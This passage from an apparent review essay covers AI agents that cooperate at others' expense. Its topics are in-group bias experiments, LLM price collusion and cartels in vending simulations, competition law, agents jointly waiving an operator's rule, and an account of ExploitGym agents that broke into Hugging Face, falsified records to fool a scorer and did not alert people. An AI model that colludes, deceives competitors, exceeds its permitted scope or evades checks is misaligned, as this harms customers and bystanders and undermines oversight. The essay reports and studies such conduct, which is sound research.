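If the preference persists, it will harm people who write for themselves, including those who can't afford a good model. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this harm a "gate tax". But a job applicant who uses the employer's favourite model gains from the same bias, so the bias favours a style of writing rather than machines as such. The bias would come closer to excluding people as such if only AI agents and the companies that own them had access to the best models, a possibility that Laurito and colleagues describe as speculative.

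### Partners labelled as AI or human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested directly whether agents treat people worse than other agents. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent share points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 divisions. Any division that gave one recipient more gave the other less. In some versions of the task, favouring an insider took more from the outsider than it gave the insider.

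When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group. When Wang and colleagues told them that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared, and the agents chose divisions near the middle. The favouritism returned when the agents were unsure whether the others were human.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to two separate habits. Models learn from human writing to favour a group they belong to, and they also learn a rule to treat people well, which they apply only when they recognise a person. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support for the first habit in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had not yet been trained to be helpful assistants, praised their own group and disparaged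 others.

In the experiment, agents that knew the other group was human treated its members better than they treated an outside group of AIs, which gives little support to the fear that agents exclude people for being human. But an agent on the internet often can't tell whether it is dealing with a person, so someone who can't prove they are human might be treated like an unfamiliar AI. And if agents treat people better, other agents have a reason to pose as people, which would make genuine claims to be human less believable.

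The evidence is also weak. The "humans" existed only as a description, so no real person gained or lost points. Finding no statistically significant bias doesn't prove that the treatment was exactly equal. Like the die-rolling experiment with students, the task doesn't distinguish loyalty from hostility.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied a different label. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each model received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and was split equally, so each point a model put in returned only 0.8 points to that model. If both contributed everything, each earned 16 points per round, compared with 10 if neither contributed.

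Long and Teplica told some models only that they were playing "another AI agent", and told others, falsely, that they were playing a copy of themselves. They also instructed the models to put the group first, to put themselves first, or simply to follow the rules. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instructions. In the second version, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models who they were playing, and didn't ask for their reasoning.

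| Model | First version, group first | First version, self first | Second version, group first | Second version, self first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first version, public-spirited models contributed less when they believed they were playing against themselves, while selfish models contributed more. When both players had neutral instructions, this belief changed contributions by about half a point or less. The effects were much smaller in the second version, and some changed direction.

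A third version used groups of four real copies. Sonnet 4 with public-spirited instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it faced copies, though in pairs it had contributed less. Qwen3 with selfish instructions also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

The label clearly affects how these models behave, but it doesn't reliably make them more cooperative with other AIs. Long and Teplica didn't include a partner labelled as human, so their study can't show whether models cooperate more with AIs than with people.

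### Why similar agents might find cooperation easy

The selfish models' extra generosity in the first version makes sense if a model predicts that its copy will make the same decision. The only likely results are then 16 points each or 10 points each, and generosity leads to the higher score.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. They gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar their partner's decisions were to their own. Without a score, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly every time. With one, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

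The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of its choices when the score was 80%, then stopped as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose almost at random.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about everyone's welfare. Kundu and colleagues model it with a number $b$, the chance that a partner will change its strategy in the same way if the agent changes its own. In the duopoly, a firm that breaks the cartel earns 1,125 if its rival stays in and 900 if the rival breaks it too. On average it earns

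$$900\,b + 1125\,(1-b) = 1125 - 225\,b.$$

Keeping to the cartel earns 1,012.5, so a firm that reasons this way will keep to it if $b$ is at least one half. Two sellers whose agents run on similar models could then sustain a high price without exchanging messages or fearing retaliation. The sellers' customers would lose as much as they would from an ordinary cartel, although neither agent would have any attitude to humans.

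The reasoning is controversial because one firm's choice doesn't cause the other's. If the rival has already decided, breaking the cartel earns more whatever the rival has chosen. GPT-5.4 mini tended to argue this way, which explains why even a score of 100% didn't change its choice. The method also works less well in larger groups. If an agent has four partners and each has an independent 90% chance of following it, all four will follow only 66% of the time.

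Many AI agents will probably be similar, because companies train their models on overlapping text and many customers choose the same few models. An agent may therefore be able to predict which offer a similar agent will accept, or how it will interpret a vague promise. Unlike people, whose minds others can't inspect, software agents could also make commitments that others can inspect, like the charitable funds whose programs read each other's code.

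These advantages are limited because principals may give different secret instructions to two agents that share a model, and reading a language model's code doesn't reveal what it will do. Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy would need the same model, the same surrounding software and the same prompt. Their results also suggest that models are bad at judging similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, so a partner could win their trust with a meaningless number. Being copies doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate, either. The three agents that sabotaged each other's translation work in Anthropic's test were copies of one model, and so were the o3 agents that withheld information from their teammates.

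A model that cooperates only with similar partners might defect against people because they score low on similarity. It would need no rule about humans to do this, and a person could do little to change the score. Kundu and colleagues tested only AI partners, so this remains a conjecture.

### Pairs of people, pairs of agents and mixed pairs

Testing whether pairs of AI agents cooperate more than mixed pairs of one AI and one person requires an experiment that includes both. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) comes close, comparing mixed pairs with pairs of people. In it, 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person. Each player earned 30 points in a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.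 Everyone played seven games, and people who faced the AI knew it.

| Pair | Conversation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Person and GPT-5.2 | None | 45.3% |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 81.2% |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83.2% |
| Two people | Before every round | 69.0% |

When players talked before every round, mixed pairs cooperated more than pairs of people did, partly because the AI was reliable. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of its games and rarely defected first, so when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always started it. People cooperated only about 8 points more with the AI than with each other, and this difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

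The comparison isn't perfect, because the people who talked to the AI were in Lancaster and had two minutes to chat, while the pairs of people were in Birmingham and had 40 seconds. Anwar and Georgalos allowed the extra time because the AI took longer to reply, and they don't expect the difference in city to matter.

Anwar and Georgalos didn't pair GPT-5.2 with itself. Its behaviour mostly resembled tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who follow it without mistakes cooperate throughout the game, so two copies of GPT-5.2 would probably cooperate more than any of the pairs in the table. Anwar and Georgalos also mention an earlier experiment in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates in a repeated game.

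The ranking may be different when players meet only once. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare models with people, cites cooperation rates of 65% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for humans in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But most of the newer models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected almost every time in such a game unless they had a similarity score, so pairs of these models would cooperate less than pairs of people. Whether AI agents cooperate more with each other depends heavily on the model and on whether the players expect to meet again.

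People's attitudes to machines could also make cooperation more likely between two agents than between an agent and a person. In a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos summarise, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. This "machine penalty" is clearest in games played only once and without conversation.

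In a repeated game, exploiting a machine can be a mistake. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 7 points in that round. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player loses 13 points in each later round, and there are four later rounds on average. GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people usually do, yet without conversation, about 40% of the people seemed to follow a strategy of always defecting against it.

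If agents can choose their partners, such behaviour might lead them to avoid people. A company's agent that regularly earns 30 points a round with other agents, but less with people, has a financial reason to prefer agents even if it treats every partner by the same rules. People could then lose access to profitable deals because some of them had been unreliable partners. But Anwar and Georgalos's results suggest a simple remedy, since a single conversation before each game raised people's cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%.

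## Whether AI sellers form cartels

Pricing is the best-measured case of AI agents cooperating at the expense of outsiders, because prices are easy to record and economists can calculate what competing firms would charge. In many experiments, AI sellers charged more than that. It is less clear whether they keep prices high the way a cartel does, by punishing members who undercut the rest.

### How repeated sales support a high price

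In the duopoly, a firm that breaks the agreement gains 112.5 in that round. If its rival then returns to making 30 units for good, the cheating firm earns 112.5 less in every later round than it would have under the agreement. One round of punishment cancels the gain, and a second turns it into a loss. The threat is believable because the rival earns 900 by returning to 30 units, but only 843.75 by keeping its output low.

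Let $\delta$ be the chance of another round. A seller that cheats can expect to lose $112.5\,\delta/(1-\delta)$ in later rounds, which exceeds its gain from cheating when $\delta$ is above one half. Two sellers who expect to keep meeting can therefore keep the monopoly price without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

Researchers often summarise such markets with a profit index:

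$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the firms earned, $\pi^N$ is their profit in the competitive equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ is what a monopolist who owned them all would earn. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

A high profit index doesn't prove that there is a cartel, and a low one doesn't prove that customers are safe. If one duopolist makes 22.5 units and the other takes advantage by making 30, their joint profit of 1,968.75 gives an index of 0.75. If the firms instead cut their total output too far, to 30 units, the price is 70 and they earn 1,800, the same as under competition. The profit index is then 0, although the customers' surplus has fallen from 1,800 to 450. An index calculated the same way from prices would be 2.

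### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known early experiment in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The program tries prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the best one in the table. Pairs of these programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both gradually returned to the high price.

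The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a competitor could easily exploit them. Many economists therefore doubted that firms would use anything similar.

The main field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors. German petrol stations have to report every price change, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations with no nearby competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it, by 28% according to a 2020 version of the paper. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit software that slowly learned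 not to undercut rivals, but Assad and colleagues couldn't examine how the software worked.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents play 300 rounds of the same pricing game that Calvano's programs had played. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw past prices and its own notes, but it couldn't send messages and wasn't told that its competitor was a computer.

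Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive strategies and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. Agents without the reminder about lower prices also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the reminder gave the others no new information. A regulator would find it hard to ban an instruction to protect the employer's profit.

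To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. This suggests that agents kept prices high to avoid retaliation and that they retaliated when a competitor cut prices. The evidence for the first claim is stronger because it comes from an intervention, not just from prices that moved together.

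Such agents may already matter outside the laboratory. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Agents that can talk to each other have made explicit agreements to fix prices. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which models manage vending machines for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. In February 2026 it reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in a version where several models compete at the same location. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model praised its own "pricing coordination". The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers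 and later denied it.

A follow-up post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, reports that Opus 4.8, a later model, often declined to collude, apparently because it feared the consequences. One agent reasoned that raising prices with a competitor was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. An agent that declines only out of fear may collude if it thinks it won't be caught.

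Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The training change that Anthropic credited with removing such behaviour from Opus 4.8 therefore seems only to have reduced it. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

In a test that summer, AI agents were willing to fix prices, but their cartels were often too unreliable to last. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. They were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two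 and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

### Testing whether anyone punishes a price cut

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue that high prices and profits can't show whether agents are colluding. They call a cartel enforced if rivals respond to a price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable. Observed prices often can't reveal how rivals would respond, because nobody cuts prices in a stable cartel.

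Their main test copies a running market, including every agent's notes and, as far as possible, the random numbers it will use. In one copy they force an agent to cut its price for a single round, then compare its rival's behaviour in the two copies. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced to charge 1.63, a rival that also charges 1.63 in the next round has a response of 1. Even without a cartel, a firm that cares only about its current profit has a response of 0.29 to 0.44 in this game.

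Three other checks support the test. Tran and Yu changed the currency so that all prices were ten times larger, which shouldn't affect the index if agents understand the market. They also ran agents that could not collude, for example because they were told to care only about the current round. They told other agents to punish cheats and confirmed that the test detected the punishment.

The table shows some results from the pricing game. For the agents that Tran and Yu trained themselves, it gives the first training run of each kind.

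| Agent | Price index | Profit index | Rival's response to a cut | Does cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | −1.69 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
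| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 1.86 | −0.21 | 0.09 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 1.23 | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The Q-learning programs punished price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues had found. Most of the language models that Tran and Yu used without further training did not. Without that training, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Its index also changed a great deal when the currency changed. It seems to have picked prices that looked reasonable as numbers without working out what customers would pay.

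Training changed the small model's pricing, and the change depended on the rival. Against copies of itself, the model learned to charge its cost plus about a half, close to the competitive price, whatever the other firm did. Against tit-for-tat, which copied the model's last price, undercutting soon brought the rival's price down too, so the model learned to keep its price high. Against the cheat, which undercut the monopoly price in about half the rounds, the model learned to match price cuts.

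Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both the pair trained against tit-for-tat and the pair trained against the cheat charged twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Tran and Yu also forced one firm in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the pair trained against tit-for-tat, the other firm did nothing, because the model had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish others, and the firm that cut its price gained 0.39 of a round's competitive profit. In the pair trained against the cheat, the other firm matched the cut in full and the cut lost money.

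That enforcement was fragile, appearing in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the language models learned without help to start the costly price war that would have stopped the cheating. They almost never tried one, so training could not reinforce it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to start one in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

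Of the models that Tran and Yu ran without training, GPT-5.2 most clearly punished price cuts. It matched a rival's 10% price cut in full. When Tran and Yu told it to care only about the current round, in the same position, it matched about 40% of the cut, no more than a firm with no interest in punishing would. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In others it charged more than a monopolist would, so customers paid more and the firms earned less than under competition.

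These results weaken one part of Fish and colleagues' evidence, because an agent that cared only about the current round produced the same link between its price and its rival's last price that they had interpreted as punishment. However, Tran and Yu didn't retest GPT-4, and their runs were shorter. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since an agent can keep its price high for fear of a price war even if its rival would never start one.

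The trained models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and they faced a single rival at a time. Larger models may learn price wars more easily. The test would miss an agent that ignores a one-round price cut but punishes a longer one.

### Why the remedy differs, and why customers pay either way

The high price hurts customers just as much whether or not anyone enforces it. In this game, a unit costs 1 to make and the competitive price is about 1.47, but both pairs of copies charged 2. Under the game's demand formula, that increase reduces the share of potential customers who buy from 94% to 67%, and customers lose about twice what the firms gain.

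The cause of a high price matters to anyone trying to lower it. If agents enforce a cartel by punishing price cuts, a firm that cuts its price loses money, so a regulator has to stop the punishment or make collusion less profitable. If nobody would punish a cut, one firm can gain by changing its model or instructions or by testing a lower price, and a new competitor could undercut the others without starting a price war.

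When agents charge more than a monopolist would, their owners are losing money and have a reason to fix the problem. The pair trained against tit-for-tat is more worrying, because owners who earn one and a half times the competitive profit may never check whether a lower price would earn more.

Sometimes the learning method itself produces cartel-like behavior. Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning programs that traded an asset on private information. The programs traded cautiously, much as a cartel would, but they didn't react when a rival traded more. Random price movements had made bold trades look bad early on, so the programs had stopped trying them. They no longer traded cautiously when they also learned from what their other options would have earned.

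Tran and Yu acknowledge that the distinction is less sharp for AI than for people. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts because of a rule it had written in its notes, and changing one sentence of its objective stopped the punishment. Human cartels are harder to change. Prices can also rise without collusion when firms use software that automatically reacts to a competitor's price.

### What competition law reaches

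Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Neither generally forbids a firm from setting a high price because it has independently predicted how its competitors will react. Two agents that learn to match each other's prices without communicating may therefore break no law.

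By contrast, a prosecutor could use the emails in the vending simulation as evidence of an agreement if real firms' agents had sent them, though a court would have to decide whether an agent's promise counts as its owner's. American officials have signalled that they won't accept ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

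Recent American rules mostly concern competitors who share pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each buying the same pricing software. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and would let it train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

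California's law on common pricing algorithms, in force since January 2026, covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law still requires an agreement or coercion, but it makes lawsuits harder to dismiss early. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows the recommendations of software that coordinates rents counts as having made an unlawful agreement.

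The main European precedent is the 2016 *Eturas* case, which concerned a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose operator had announced a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that travel agencies that knew of the announcement and didn't distance themselves from it could be presumed to have colluded. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission warned that competitors can also exchange sensitive information indirectly through a shared pricing tool.

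These rules fit a company that collects rivals' data and advises them all. They fit less well when two shops separately use the same language model and the model reads only their public prices. Extending the law to all high prices would also be a problem, because a seller can't easily avoid responding to a competitor's public prices.

### Anti-cartel measures for agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes sanctions for AI agents that include lowering a learning agent's reward, taking away its tools and banning it from a marketplace. In one experiment it cites, Q-learning programs received a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. A regulator would need a better benchmark than the market average, because no seller is above it when all charge the same high price. A developer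 can also evade a ban by slightly changing the agent and returning it under a new name.

Leniency programs reduce or waive the penalty for the first cartel member to confess. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a truck manufacturers' cartel to European authorities. An AI agent might not be able to confess this way, since it can learn to keep prices high without having any concept of collusion.

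Banerjee (2023) proposes that the marketplace guarantee the revenue of the first agent to cut its price, in case the others cut theirs to punish it. This doesn't require a confession. If agents understand the guarantee, they no longer need to fear punishment, so prices fall and the marketplace never has to pay. The guarantee could also help agents that fear a price war nobody would start, but it wouldn't affect an agent that uses a fixed markup. Agents might also take turns colluding and claiming the guaranteed revenue.

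Marketplaces could delay or combine the information that sellers receive about each other, which makes a price cut harder to notice and punish. They could also encourage sellers to use different models. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* reports that Keppo and colleagues found less collusion in experiments when there were more agents and their algorithms were more varied.

Monitoring can catch high prices whatever their cause, and Garra's penalty for overcharging worked without proof of a cartel. But monitoring requires an estimate of the competitive price, which is much harder to make for a real shop than for a simulated one. To find out why a price is high, auditors could replay past rounds with one seller's price changed, as Tran and Yu did. They would need copies of the agents, or at least a realistic replica of the market, and companies have a reason not to help. One law firm,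 which Fish and colleagues cite, advises clients not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

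## Whether agents on shared tasks harm principals and bystanders

When agents cooperate on prices, the harm to outsiders is fairly easy to measure. It is harder to measure when they cooperate on other work, such as testing software or checking each other's code, and the harm may fall on their own principal as well as on strangers. In the most serious known case, a group of agents attacked a company that had no part in their task.

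### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

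OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and records. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to tasks that had no solution. On 8 July an agent that had found its task impossible left a request for help in a piece of shared software. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

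The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly expected a program to check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this program, and some thought Hugging Face might hold information about it.

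On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of those already active on the board.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code in 41 places in the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. The agents also harmed their principal, OpenAI, by breaking into parts of its systems and spoiling a test meant to measure their skill.

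The agents gained little or nothing from the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way past the scorer by 13 July. Early on 12 July, most of the attack's coordinators stopped running for unknown reasons. The group's score would have reflected some wasted effort but none of the damage to Hugging Face.

### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more than Wijk and colleagues do, but the two accounts are compatible because most agents had both motives. Wijk and colleagues didn't have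 time to check the classification closely.

Neither account suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. Like the two bakers, they harmed outsiders without disliking them. One of the company's employees said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Another agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart the company's machines, though it kept using the credentials.

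The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. This put Hugging Face off limits, but the stated penalty was a failed task and was unrelated to harm to others. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

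A few agents held back or objected, though such objections rarely changed what agents did. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked account to ask for access, but first asked for consent on the message board. A third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the second dropped the idea.

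Agents were much more considerate towards each other. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, then went ahead after others urged it to make the sacrifice. Rose and colleagues noted that the attack on Hugging Face left no agent worse off, but some agents did lose their runs because of the wider project. Many volunteers thought that seeing a flag had already disqualified them. They were wrong, so they may have given up full marks to help their peers.

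OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official communication tool. When it reviewed earlier training, it found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels even without the tool, and that training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the main model, serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of legitimate teamwork training, which supports the view that training for cooperation can also produce collusion. However, cheating increased during the same training, so the agents may have learned to do whatever earned a reward, including using other agents.

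### What they hid and whom they told

The agents put a lot of effort into deceiving automated checks. At least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% falsified a few entries, in what appear to have been small tests. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom reasoned about hiding from people. The clearest examples include an agent that described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms.

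The agents didn't alert people either. In about 1,300 records, only three to six agents considered it, and none tried. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Several posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating the rule-breaking group as the authority on the rules. Agents might report more often if developers gave them an easy way to reach a person and told them that reporting was part of the job, but the incident doesn't show whether that would be enough.

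The agents rarely hid from people, so a human could have learned a great deal by reading their records. But records only help if someone reads them and acts, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the shared software, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and resumed its tests on 7 July. It didn't detect the activity of the group that attacked Hugging Face until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

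The finding that agents seldom hid from people is also less certain than the size of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it, though about 5% of the agents ran on that same model. Its reviews tended to reflect the point of view of the agents, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The researchers couldn't question the internal model behind the other 95%. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal.

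### Offers of an unfair advantage

Unlike the ExploitGym test, experiments designed to study collusion can isolate an agent's choice, but researchers have to invent the temptation. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* offered players in two four-player games a secret tool to share with a partner. In one game, players bluffed at cards. In the other, they gathered apples and cleaned a river to keep the apples growing. The tool was either a private channel or a strategic hint. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and an agent could refuse it without penalty.

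Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hint, at least 98% of the time, even though the experimenters described them as unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the experimenters described the same tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49% of the time. Four newer models also accepted under the neutral wording. An agent that refuses only offers labeled unfair gives little protection, because a real conspirator wouldn't add the label.

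Claude's refusals are hard to interpret because it also turned down two fair tools that were open to every player. Qwen accepted the fair tools every time, so it seems to have been responding to the description of unfairness.

A single refusal could still prevent an alliance, because both partners had to agree. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hint every time but nearly always picked Claude as their partner. Claude declined, and only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance.

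The instructions told agents to maximise their survival and points, which gave them no reason to care about the other players. When the experimenters removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the private channel. The eight openly available models didn't change, so their willingness to collude didn't depend on being told to win, though a game with points may imply that goal.

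Four small models then played using the tools, and the allies did better than everyone else. This is weaker evidence of the models' inclinations than the offers are, because the hint in the card game told partners not to challenge each other. The losers were also opponents in a game, not bystanders, and an agent might reasonably think tricks are acceptable in a bluffing game.

### Pairs that waive a rule together

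Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied agents that cheat their principal. Cahyono (2026) reports in *Sticky Collusion* that pairs of agents broke the operator's rule together in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to break the rule, while in others one agent privately decided to relax it.

Cahyono used the same set-up to test whether the habit lasts. Two agents each look for bugs in a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but messages can hold only 200, so an agent that obeys the rule has to reject everything. Yet a correct verdict earns 10 points, and the work is usually sound, so accepting it usually earns the points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

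He let pairs play until they had colluded twice, saved their histories, and restarted them under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change after collusion began | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
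| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to sustain it. The penalty was a weak deterrent, though. If the penalty came out of the 10 points for a correct verdict, an agent ended up with nothing whether it accepted or rejected sound work.

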